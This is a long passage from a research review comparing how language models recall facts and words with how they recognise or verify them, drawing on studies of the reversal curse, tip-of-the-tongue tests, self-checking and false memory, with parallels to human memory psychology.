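| GPT-4.1 | Reversed | 77.4% | 92.0% | 89% | +12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Direct | 88.9% | 96.2% | 95% | +6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Reversed | 83.0% | 96.0% | 95% | +12 |

After this correction, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 benefit from the options only on reversed questions. Gemini 3 Flash benefits on both kinds, but twice as much on reversed ones.

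The correction may be too severe. A model that guessed independently on each attempt would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing, because it would need to be right in most of the eight attempts at both wordings. But a model that favored one option for no good reason might choose it every time, and would pass on about a quarter of such questions. GPT-5's true advantage is therefore probably between −2 and +3 points on direct questions, and between 14 and 17 points on reversed ones.

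The models had no chance to write out reasoning, so they did not gain these points by eliminating options step by step. However, the reversed questions might have had easier wrong options. In the example about Love and Money, one of the wrong options is Friends Again, a band that the question mentions. But the pattern persisted when Calderon and colleagues compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. In a summary published in August 2026, they conclude that the reversal curse is "a recall problem".

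### Using the fact in the direction it was learned

The options may help by letting the model use a fact in the direction it was trained on. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They trained six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description, and for the others the description came first. The open-ended score is the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the model's reply.

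| Order in training | Question asks for | Open-ended score | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the second row, the models could hardly ever name the person described, but they usually picked the right name out of four. The wrong names also came from the training sentences, so familiarity with a name was not enough. A model that has learned to go from "Daphne Barrington" to the film can retrieve the description for each name on the list and compare it with the question. This resembles Hanley's account of human recognition, in which a person shown "ache" has to retrieve "tooth".

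The last row shows the opposite. The models could usually name the person when they were given only the description, but did little better than chance when they were also given four names to choose from. The multiple-choice question contained all the information in the open-ended one, so they could have answered it the same way and then looked for a match. By the corrected premise, they had a good cue but failed to use it. This resembles people recalling words they failed to recognise, though in Tulving's experiment the recognition test had removed the useful cue.

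This last result also makes it less likely that the models merely associated names with descriptions in the same sentence. Under that simpler explanation, the order of name and description should not have mattered, and the models should have done equally well in multiple choice on both groups of celebrities.

Lin and colleagues propose that models tend to start from names when they look for a relevant fact. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The subject of that fact was a name at least 70% of the time in every condition, and more than 90% of the time for real celebrities. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When given his name and three others as options, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work and chose Pendleton.

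A model's written explanation may not match how it chooses when it answers immediately, so Lin and colleagues also looked inside two Llama 2 models to estimate how much each part of the question influenced the answer. Names had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers, which fits their proposal.

The problem was hard to remove. Longer training on description-first sentences left multiple-choice scores near chance. Training on multiple-choice questions about other fictional people improved answers about those people, but not about the original ones. Lin and colleagues do not know what causes the preference for names, and did not show that it exists in the leading commercial models.

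Their account would explain the results for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. In WikiProfile, reversed questions ask for whichever item came first in the article. The answer options include that item, so the model can work forwards from it. Direct questions already contain the first item, so the options should add little. This is conjecture, because nobody has traced the direction in which GPT-5 retrieves these facts, and its training text may have stated many of them in both orders.

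If the account is right, verification should show the same benefit. The question "Did Daphne Barrington direct *A Journey Through Time*?" includes the name, so a model could start from it without other options. Neither group of researchers tested this, since both used multiple choice.

### Answers missing from a thousand attempts

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored answers in the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the official answer if it was missing. They then scored each candidate in three main ways:

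- **Generation:** how likely the model is to write the candidate when it sees the question.
- **Verification:** how likely the model is to reply "True" when it sees the question with the candidate.
- **Probe:** how likely the candidate is to be right according to a simple classifier, which the researchers had trained on other questions to read the model's internal activity.

For each method, they calculated how often a right answer to a question scored higher than a wrong one. Random scores would get half of these comparisons right under any method, so chance does not favour verification. Verification did better than generation for all three models and all four types of question. The probe scored higher than verification by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2.

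One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The six different candidates were Gemma 2's answers plus the official answer, which the researchers added. Two were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight comparisons. Generation got three of them right, verification five and the probe all eight.

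However, a model can rank answers correctly and still fail to verify them. This model gave "Volvo Buses" a 98% chance of being true, but it gave "BMW Group" the same score and "BMW" 94%, so with a 50% cut-off it would have accepted all three. Its verification scores contained some information about the answer, but converting them to yes or no would have lost most of it.

For 7.2% of questions, the model produced no right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong one. How impressive this is depends on the number of wrong answers. With four, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five, but with hundreds it would almost never do so.

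The probe is also separate from the model, so it shows that the model's internal activity contains information about which answer is right, but not that the model can use that information when asked to verify an answer. Calderon and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, suggest that a better prompt might bring out such knowledge without a probe, as the start of a Wikipedia article does.

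This hidden knowledge was of limited practical use. The models got 21.2% of questions right when they built each answer by choosing the most likely word at every step. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. If the official answer had always been among the candidates, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

### Lines of poetry

The largest gaps come from poetry. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested models on ghazals by Hafez and Saadi, which are Persian poems made up of couplets. Each model was given the poet's name and the first line of a couplet, and had to either write the second line, with small errors allowed, or pick it from three options.

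| Model | Poet | Completed the line | Picked the line | Picked, corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | Hafez | 44.5% | 92.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | Saadi | 2.6% | 85.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Hafez | 9.6% | 58.9% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Saadi | 0.4% | 61.2% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hafez | 0.2% | 51.6% | 27% |

Both distractors were real lines by the same poet in the same metre, and one came from the same poem, so neither the poet's style nor familiarity with a line was enough to identify the answer. The models could also recite poetry. GPT-5.2 completed 92.6% of lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, perhaps because they appeared more often in its training text.

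But the models may have picked lines that made sense after the first one, without having stored the couplet. When Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh added a prose explanation of the couplet, Gemma 3 27B picked the right line 95.2% of the time but still completed only 0.2% of the couplets. A person who read Persian could match the explanation to the line without having seen the poem.

Hints gave little evidence that the models had stored the lines. Giving GPT-5.2 two important words from the missing line raised its completion rate for Saadi from 2.6% to 7.6%, but lowered it for Hafez from 44.5% to 33.8%. If the model had stored most of the lines it could pick out, we might expect the two words to help it recall more of them. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that models may sometimes recognise a line by its meaning, style or metre rather than from memory.

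## Whether a recognised word was stored or worked out from the options

The same doubt applies to any multiple-choice test, because the right option may stand out simply by fitting the question. Xia and colleagues tried to separate memory from inference using single words and their definitions, with methods borrowed from research on people who know a word but cannot produce it.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

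The main method dates from Brown and McNeill's 1966 paper, *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*. They read the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students. Students who felt sure they knew a word and were about to remember it wrote down whatever they could about it. This happened 360 times. In the 233 cases where the researchers could establish which word the student was looking for, students guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. While searching for "sampan", students thought of words that sounded similar, such as "Saipan" and "sarong", and words with a similar meaning, such as "houseboat".

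People might guess a first letter from a general sense of which letters rare words tend to start with. Alan Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, describes how Koriat and Lieblich checked this by asking people to guess the first letters of words they said they did not know. People guessed correctly for 10% of these words, compared with 71% of words on the tip of the tongue. Educated guessing may therefore explain some of the correct letters, but not most of them.

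*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) used a different method. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) gives the example of a person who cannot name the largest planet in the solar system. The person predicts whether they would recognise the answer, then chooses between Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart found such predictions fairly accurate, and Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies agreed. Researchers took this as a sign that the missing answers were still in memory, but Nelson and colleagues point out that a person can also find the right option by eliminating the others.

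### Sorting the failures

Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, define this state in people as a feeling that one can or will remember something. Xia and colleagues classified each failure by what the model could do and, at least at first, ignored models' self-reports.

The 1,503 English definitions came from WordNet, a database of English words, and the 903 Chinese ones came from a Taiwanese dictionary. Proper names and any definition that gave away part of the word were removed. Qwen2.5-72B then reworded the definitions so that a model could not simply complete a dictionary entry it had seen before. Qwen also listed other words that should count as correct.

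Six open models, four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1, attempted all 2,406 items. As with "unilateralism", a failure meant no acceptable answer in 21 attempts, 20 of them with some randomness. This is a strict standard, but it does not prove that a model could never produce the word. If a model gives a word on one attempt in ten, the word will be missing from all 20 random attempts 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which the researchers had chosen to be harder.

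In the recognition test, the wrong options were a word with similar spelling, a word with an overlapping definition and a random word of similar length and frequency. Xia and colleagues gave each model the options in four orders. They counted a word as recognised if the model picked it in at least three orders and as unrecognised if it picked it in one or none. They excluded words picked exactly twice.

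Recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Lucky guesses cannot explain this. Models tended to choose the same word whatever the order of the options, so one lucky guess could be enough to pass. But that would happen for only about 24% of words, and the models passed the recognition test for 89% of their English failures and 78% of their Chinese ones.

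### Recognition without memory

The ratios shrink when the test is harder. Xia and colleagues replaced all three distractors with the words whose definitions overlapped most with the one shown. They also required the model to define the word correctly when given it. All six models wrote definitions, but the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B to judge those from only four. For those four, the original ratios were 10.0 to 1 and 4.3 to 1.

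| What counts as recognition | Models | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the word, original distractors | 6 | 11.2 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Picking the word, harder distractors | 6 | 5.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Harder distractors and a correct definition | 4 | 3.9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| The same, with every other failure counted as unrecognised | 4 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 |

On the strictest count, unrecognised failures outnumber recognised ones in Chinese, and Xia and colleagues treat the Chinese result as borderline. The definition test may have been too strict in that language, since Llama 3.1 8B failed it on 22% of the Chinese words it could produce unaided.

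Neither change rules out inference. The right word usually fits the definition best, so a model that only compares meanings will pick it even when the distractors are plausible. A model that can define the word can make this comparison more easily.

To see how often models choose by fit alone, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that fits the definition quite well but is not a correct answer. The four models consistently chose the decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. When the right word was restored to the same set of distractors, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Memory could explain some of that difference, but so could the right word's better fit.

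Results for rarer words also suggest that models worked out answers from the options. The researchers tested four models on 500 rarer English words, such as "tenesmus" and "muntjac", hoping to find more words that the models could neither produce nor recognise. When models failed to produce one of these words, they picked it in all four orders of the options 93.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the main English list. Models that relied on memory should have recognised fewer of the rarer words. The distractors for these words came from more distant subjects, so the models could reject them without knowing the answer.

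### One letter as a hint

Xia and colleagues rely most on a test without options. After a model had failed 21 times, they asked again and gave it the word's first letter or, in Chinese, its first character. Because a model that fails 21 times may succeed on a later attempt by luck, they also repeated the original question without a hint. The table shows how often the word appeared at least once in the new attempts, across all 5,178 failures.

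| New attempts | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Right first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The right hint helped all six models in both languages. People also recover some words just by trying again. Alan Brown describes an experiment in which Gruneberg and colleagues asked people again, a few hours later, for words they had been stuck on, and people recalled 22% of them.

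Ambiguity in the definitions seems to make no difference to how much the letter hint helps. Three annotators checked the English failures by hand because several words may fit a definition equally well, in which case the letter would only show the model which one the researchers want. A majority thought that 330 of the 640 definitions pointed to a single word. The hint added 50.5 points for those and 50.1 points for the other 310.

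Recognising a word only weakly predicted whether a hint would recover it. In English, the correct first letter led the models to produce 63% of the words they had recognised and 49% of those they had not. In Chinese, the figures were 36% and 25%. So models could often produce a word from its first letter after failing to pick it out of four options, a little like the people who recalled words they had failed to recognise. The English figure for unrecognised words is uncertain because it is based on only 159 recognition failures across the six models.

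### Retrieval or search

The hint could work in two ways. The definition may partly retrieve a particular word from the model's memory, and the letter may help retrieve the rest. Or the model may search the words it has learned for one that begins with that letter and fits the definition, as people do with crosswords. The model has learned the word in both cases, but only the first resembles having it on the tip of the tongue.

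Xia and colleagues tried the same kind of hint with invented words and decoys. For an invented word, they gave its first letter and a definition in the usual format. For a decoy, they gave the original definition with the decoy's first letter.

| The hint is the first letter or character of | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An invented word | 0% | 0–0.3% |
| A decoy | 14–21% | 11–29% |
| The right word, same definitions as the decoys | 53–73% | 20–46% |

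Each row gives the range across four models. The models never produced the invented English words and produced only one of the invented Chinese words. This shows that they were not assembling answers from the hint alone. But a search among known words would give the same result, especially since the prompt asked for a real word. Such a search would also produce decoys less often than right answers, because decoys fit the definition less well, and it would do worse after a wrong letter, because that letter rules out the right word.

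The models can find many of the missing words by searching. When the researchers gave no letter but asked the models to reason about the meaning and list some candidates, the models recovered 31 percentage points more of the English words than in the same number of plain attempts. In Chinese, the gain was only 6 points.

Two results suggest that search is not the whole explanation. In the first, Xia and colleagues compared right words with decoys that fitted the definition equally well. In English, the hint brought out 62% of the right words and 33% of the decoys, but the comparison used only 44 definitions, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the figures were almost equal, at 32% and 31%. Even the English preference might arise because the right word had appeared more often than the decoy alongside the definition's words in training.

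The second result is that the hint recovered 65% of words with the least common first letters and 56% of those with the most common. A letter that begins few English words rules out more candidates, so it should help more if the model is searching for the word. The 9-point difference is small, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a larger one.

Tulving and Pearlstone had an easier task because they knew which words their students had heard. Nobody has a comparable record of which definitions a model has linked to which words. Xia and colleagues conclude that distinguishing retrieval from search would require evidence from inside the model that it already represented the right word before it received the hint.

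### Hints for facts

Xia and colleagues also tested four models on 300 facts outside the dictionary: 120 capital cities, 90 products of two-digit numbers and 90 chemical elements. In three of the models, recognised failures again outnumbered unrecognised ones. But the right hint recovered only 2.0% of the recognised answers, and a wrong hint recovered 1.3%. The researchers therefore limit their main claim to words.

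This may underestimate how well hints work for facts. Each model failed on about 100 of the 300 items, and models of this size rarely miss capitals or chemical elements, so most of the failures were probably multiplications. A model can check a product against the options without having stored it, but knowing the first digit doesn't help it much to calculate the rest.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, obtained a very different result with ordinary factual questions. They began the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. A token is the piece of text a model writes in one step, and can be anything from a single character to a whole word. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in 16 open models. Starting with a random token instead made every model less accurate.

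Some tokens give the answer away, as "Leon" does for "Leonardo". To allow for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer and gave each question the first token of both its own answer and its partner's. A question about the host of the 1900 Olympics, for example, might receive "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They compared cases where the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability.

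The four models in this experiment abandoned their original answer about as often after the wrong start as after the right one. But they continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is better evidence of storage than the results for definitions. A model can work out from the meaning of "unilateralism" that it fits a definition, but nothing in the meaning of "Paris" shows that it hosted the Olympics in 1900. A preference for "P" requires some stored information about the event, although a preference this weak suggests the information is often incomplete or missing.

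The models could make little use of this information on their own. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B start its answer to each question with each of 36 possible characters, then keep the answer it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy improved only slightly because the model usually scored its own wrong answer higher.

### What people recognise after failing to recall

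Xia and colleagues did not test people on their definitions, a control they call decisive. The closest human figure they cite is from *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016), in which 25 students in Norway had two short attempts at each of 63 general-knowledge questions. They recalled 18.7% of the answers. When later shown four options for each question, they picked the right one for 33.7% of the questions they had missed, compared with 25% by chance.

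After correction for guessing, the students recognised about 12% of the answers they had missed. With a similar correction, the models recognised about 85% of the English words they had missed and 72% of the Chinese ones. The models also had 21 attempts at each word, so the words they missed should have been only those they found hardest.

The share of missed answers that people recognise depends on the questions. The 32 students tested by Nelson and colleagues recognised 49% of the answers they had missed, or 32% after correction, but they had also recalled more to begin with (41%). If people can recognise everything they recall, these figures imply that recognition raised the share of known answers from 19% to 28% in Norman and colleagues' experiment and from 41% to 60% in Nelson and colleagues'. In both experiments, people recognised about one and a half times as many answers as they recalled,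 compared with three to five times as many for Standing's lists of words and pictures. The human evidence most relevant to verification therefore suggests a smaller advantage for recognition than the famous list experiments do.

It also makes the models' results look less like human recognition. Either the models had stored a much larger share of the words they could not produce, or they were better at working out the answer. Definitions make inference easier because they describe the meaning of the right word, so anyone who understands the options can compare them with it. A question about which actor played Frasier offers much less to compare.

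But people might do just as well on the definitions. Brown and McNeill chose words they expected students to recognise but not to use. A fair comparison would give people and models the same definitions and options.

### What models report about their own failures

People who say a word is on the tip of their tongue usually know something about it, as their guesses at first letters show. Xia and colleagues let models reply "TOT" for a word they felt they knew but could not retrieve, or "DK" for a word they did not know. If models used these replies as people do, "TOT" should have been more common for recognised words than for unrecognised ones.

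The researchers found no clear link between recognising a word and replying "TOT" (tip of the tongue). When they rejected a model's wrong answer and then asked, the odds of a "TOT" reply were 1.06 times as high for words the model recognised as for words it did not, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.50. The replies depended far more on which company had trained the model. In a wider comparison of 14 models, Gemma 3 27B answered "TOT" for 4 of the 1,503 English words and Mistral 7B for 1,468.

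Before models tried to produce each word, the researchers also asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recognising it, and compared these ratings with signals calculated from the models' outputs and internal activity. The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked a word the model could produce above one it could not, where chance is 50%.

| Measure | Correct rankings |
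| --- | --- |
| The model's stated confidence, with the most detailed prompt | 50–59% |
| A classifier reading the model's internal activity | 58–72% |
| Agreement among the model's 20 random answers | 73–81% |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being right | 72–84% |

So the calculated signals can indicate that a model is likely to be wrong, and the classifier can do this before the model writes anything. But none of them reliably distinguished recognised failures from unrecognised ones.

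People are not much better than the models at predicting which answers they will recognise. Norman and colleagues asked students to rate how likely they were to recognise each answer they could not recall. The students rated recognised answers above unrecognised ones only 55% of the time, and their ratings were better than chance only when they could report something correct about the answer, such as another programme in which the actor had appeared. The equivalent figures for the models' stated confidence were 48% to 56%.

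Much of what the classifier detects in the calculated signals may be how difficult a word is for any model, rather than anything specific to the model being tested. Xia and colleagues could predict that model's failures better from how often the other five models had failed on the same word, with 86% to 93% of rankings correct.

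## How models judge their own answers and answers from elsewhere

In a memory experiment, the researcher chooses the wrong options. Someone who studied "lantern" may have to tell it apart from "bucket" or "candle", but usually not from the word they would have written down by mistake. When a model checks its own work, every wrong candidate is an answer to which it gave enough probability to generate it. Qwen, for example, would have to reject "isolationism", which it had given 21 times in a row. The second premise of the analogy could therefore hold for answers from elsewhere but not for the model's own.

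### A score for self-checking

Davidson and colleagues adapt their verification measure to this case. The share of wrong candidates is no longer the researcher's choice. It is the model's own error rate, α_m = 1 − U_G, where U_G is how often the model generates the right answer. The score for self-checking is

U_SV = E[(1 − α_m) P(yes | q, y*) + α_m P(no | q, ỹ)]

where ỹ is now a wrong answer that the model wrote itself. The gap is Δ = U_SV − U_G.

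If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers about basketball games from around 2013 as well as it judged the researchers' candidates, U_SV would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84. With U_G at 0.50, Δ would be 34 points. But the researchers made the wrong scores by altering the right ones, and the model might well be more willing to accept its own mistakes.

Δ can also mislead when a model is usually wrong. A model that gets 20% of questions right and rejects everything it writes has a U_SV of 0.80 and a Δ of 60 points, without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It is more useful to ask how many of the accepted answers are right. Let A be the model's accuracy, h the share of its right answers that it accepts and f the share of its wrong answers that it accepts. Keeping only the accepted answers changes accuracy by

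gain = A(1 − A)(h − f) / [Ah + (1 − A)f]

which is positive only if h is larger than f. In the table, the model always gets 50% of questions right and accepts 80% of its right answers.

| Own wrong answers accepted | Δ | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | +34 | 87% | +37 |
| 60% | +10 | 57% | +7 |
| 80% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

So the value of self-checking depends heavily on how a model treats its own mistakes, which tests with researchers' distractors do not measure.

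### The model's own mistakes as distractors

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models with up to 52 billion parameters whether proposed answers were true or false. The answers came first from existing multiple-choice tests and then from the models themselves. The models were worse at judging their own answers. The researchers suggest that these answers may lie close to the line between what a model accepts and rejects, or that models may be overconfident about what they have written.

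Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones. A small model was therefore better at judging its own answers than those of larger models. This would make sense if larger models make subtler mistakes, but a small model's overconfidence about its own answers can't explain it.

Self-checking still had some value. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be true were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short-answer questions, models also judged an answer better if they first saw five of their own answers. In one example, the model judges whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States after seeing a list that includes Monroe, Adams and Washington once each and Jefferson twice. The list might act as a cue for the right answer, or the model might just favour the name that appears most often.

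Two years later, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models write several answers to each question and choose the best, then compared that choice with an answer picked at random from the same set. The two scores are directly comparable because a model that chose blindly would do as well as the random pick. The table shows some of their results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

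| Model | Random answer | Chosen answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Llama 2 7B did so badly partly because it failed to name a valid option about a quarter of the time. Across all 14 models and four sets of tasks, only Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo made statistically significant gains, both on TriviaQA. All of these models are now several generations old. Two models trained to restore missing passages instead of predicting the next word gained 4 to 6 points on TriviaQA, but their training data also differed from the other models'.

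Jiang and colleagues then replaced the models' wrong answers with right answers to other trivia questions. The models now did much better at choosing answers than at generating them. Only the wrong answers had changed, so the models' own mistakes must have made the original task hard. The new distractors may have been too easy, though, since a model can rule out a city's name as the author of a novel without knowing who wrote it.

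### Why filtering gains so little on facts

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain by filtering their own answers. If f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that judges them, their gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J is accuracy, û_g is the score that g gives each answer, and w keeps the answers that score above a threshold. In self-checking, f and g are the same model. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

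Filtering barely helped on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, another general-knowledge test. The table shows the better of two filters for the Qwen2 models, and the largest model's result on small sudoku puzzles.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Factual questions | 13.9% | 0.04 points |
| Qwen2 7B | Factual questions | 29.1% | 0.79 points |
| Qwen2 72B | Factual questions | 41.5% | 0.28 points |
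| Qwen2 72B | Sudoku | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Song and colleagues had predicted the result for facts. They argue that a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking the answer requires the same fact. A sudoku solution is different because anyone who knows the rules can check it. If they are right, verification helps most on tasks that depend little on memory, which fits poorly with an analogy to recognition.

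However, Davidson and colleagues did find a factual gap. They suggest that Song and colleagues missed it because the Natural Questions facts are so well covered that the models had fully learned them and could generate the answers as well as they could verify them. This explanation doesn't fit the accuracy figures very well, since even the largest model in the table got 59% of its answers wrong. Perhaps the questions were a mixture of facts the model had learned thoroughly and facts it had never learned, with few in between.

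The studies also measured different things.

| Study | Source of wrong candidates | Score | Result on facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and colleagues | Researchers | Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones | Advantage for partly learned facts |
| Jiang and colleagues | The model | Chosen answer against a random one | Little or no gain |
| Jiang and colleagues, with replacements | Right answers to other questions | Chosen answer against a random one | Large gain |
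| Song and colleagues | The model | Accuracy after filtering | Gain under 1 point |

Davidson and colleagues' test always shows the model the right answer at some point, whereas a filtering test shows it only if the model wrote it. Filtering changes nothing if all 128 answers to a question are wrong or all are right. Suppose a model is always right on 40% of questions, always wrong on 50% and right half the time on the other 10%. Its accuracy is 45%, and perfect filtering would raise it only to 50%. A verifier that accepted 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones would add less than two percentage points. But with 128 attempts, the Qwen2 models probably produced a right answer to many of the questions they usually got wrong, so a lack of right answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

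Identifying the questions it is likely to get wrong also doesn't improve a model's score under filtering. Song and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so rejecting every answer to a hard question doesn't raise the score. Kadavath and colleagues counted only the questions on which the model accepted its answer, so a model that recognised hard questions would do well on their measure even if it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within any question. Recognising hard questions is useful if the model can leave them unanswered, but it is different from recognising the right answer.

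### Checking another model's answers

Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers to mathematics problems. The gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 37 models and nine sets of problems. Each verifier judged its own answers, those from other models in its family and those from other families. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. To check that this measure predicts real improvement, they had 12 models answer up to ten times, stopping when a verifier accepted an answer. The actual gains closely followed the predictions.

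Models gained the least when they checked their own answers and the most when a model from another family checked them. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

One reason may be that the better models had already checked their work. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that missed a mistake on its first check is less likely to catch it on a second.

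Lu and colleagues propose that models also favour solutions that resemble their own. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. But this may be because similar models make the same mistakes. A verifier that solves the problem itself and reaches the same wrong answer will accept that answer even if it has no preference for familiar reasoning.

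A model's poor self-checking is also difficult to attribute to favouritism, because the questions it gets wrong tend to be hard for it and it may be bad at judging anyone's answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counting only the difference as self-preference.

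Verification also helped more with mathematics, logic and sudoku than with questions that depend on knowledge of science or the social world. Lu and colleagues give much the same explanation as Song and colleagues, that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

### Producing an answer and comparing

This explanation assumes that a model checks a fact by recalling it. A model could do this by producing its own answer and accepting the candidate only if the two match. Suppose each question has a single right answer, which the model produces with probability A. It then accepts the right candidate with probability A. It accepts a wrong candidate only if it happens to produce the same wrong answer, with probability m. On an even mix of right and wrong candidates, its accuracy is

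(A + 1 − m) / 2

and correcting for guessing turns this into A − m. So a model that verifies in this way can never have a verification advantage, and it falls behind its own generation score whenever its mistakes match the wrong candidates. If the candidates come from the model itself, they often will. By this method, Qwen would have accepted "isolationism" every time.

Filtering a model's answers by comparing them with a second attempt can still be worthwhile. Suppose a model gives the right answer half the time and each of five wrong answers a tenth of the time. A second attempt confirms a right answer with probability 0.5 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. The share of confirmed answers that are right is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%. The check works like a vote, and it helps because the model's mistakes are spread across several answers. If the model gave the right answer 30% of the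 time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time, only 16% of confirmed answers would be right, compared with 30% without the check.

The basketball results show that models do more than compare a given answer with their own. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of the right scores, whereas comparing would have led it to accept only about half. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this, because the model accepted only 12% of the wrong scores. Comparing also doesn't explain why the models that had learned an updated fact accepted the old answer as well, since they almost never produced it any more.

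The model must have had some other information about the candidate. It may have retrieved part of the score, or it may have rated the right score as more plausible without retrieving anything specific, which would be closer to familiarity.

### How familiarity misleads people

A sense of plausibility or familiarity can help when recall fails, but it can easily be wrong. In 1995, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of words, each built around a related word that was left out. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". The students recalled the missing words 40% of the time. In a later recognition test, they said they had heard 84% of the missing words and 86% of the words that were on the lists. Psychologists call this the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure because it built on an earlier version by James Deese.

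Repetition has a smaller effect on belief. In Hasher and colleagues' experiment on the illusory truth effect, the average rating for repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings for new statements barely changed.

The students who accepted "sleep" thought they had heard a word they had not, whereas the people who rated repeated statements more highly had met them before but took this as a sign that they were true. A model that checks facts by plausibility could make either kind of mistake, by accepting an answer that merely fits the subject or one that often appears in its training text.

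### False memories in models

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 the word-list test, using 120 words from eight of Roediger and McDermott's lists. The model recognised every studied word. It also accepted 11.4% of the missing words that the lists suggested, compared with 5.3% of other unstudied words.

This bears only a slight resemblance to the human effect, although Cao and colleagues consider the two highly consistent. People accepted the missing words almost as often as words that were on the list, whereas GPT-4.1 rejected nearly nine in ten of the missing words. Two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected all of them. The task was also easier for the models, because the list was still in their input during the test and they could check each word against it.

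Another of their experiments produced much higher error rates. The model studied a list of made-up objects paired with made-up locations, then judged whether pairs had been on the list. The wrong pairs combined objects and locations that had both appeared, but not together. The model wrongly accepted 17% of these new combinations when each object and location had appeared in one studied pair, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. It recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs in both cases.

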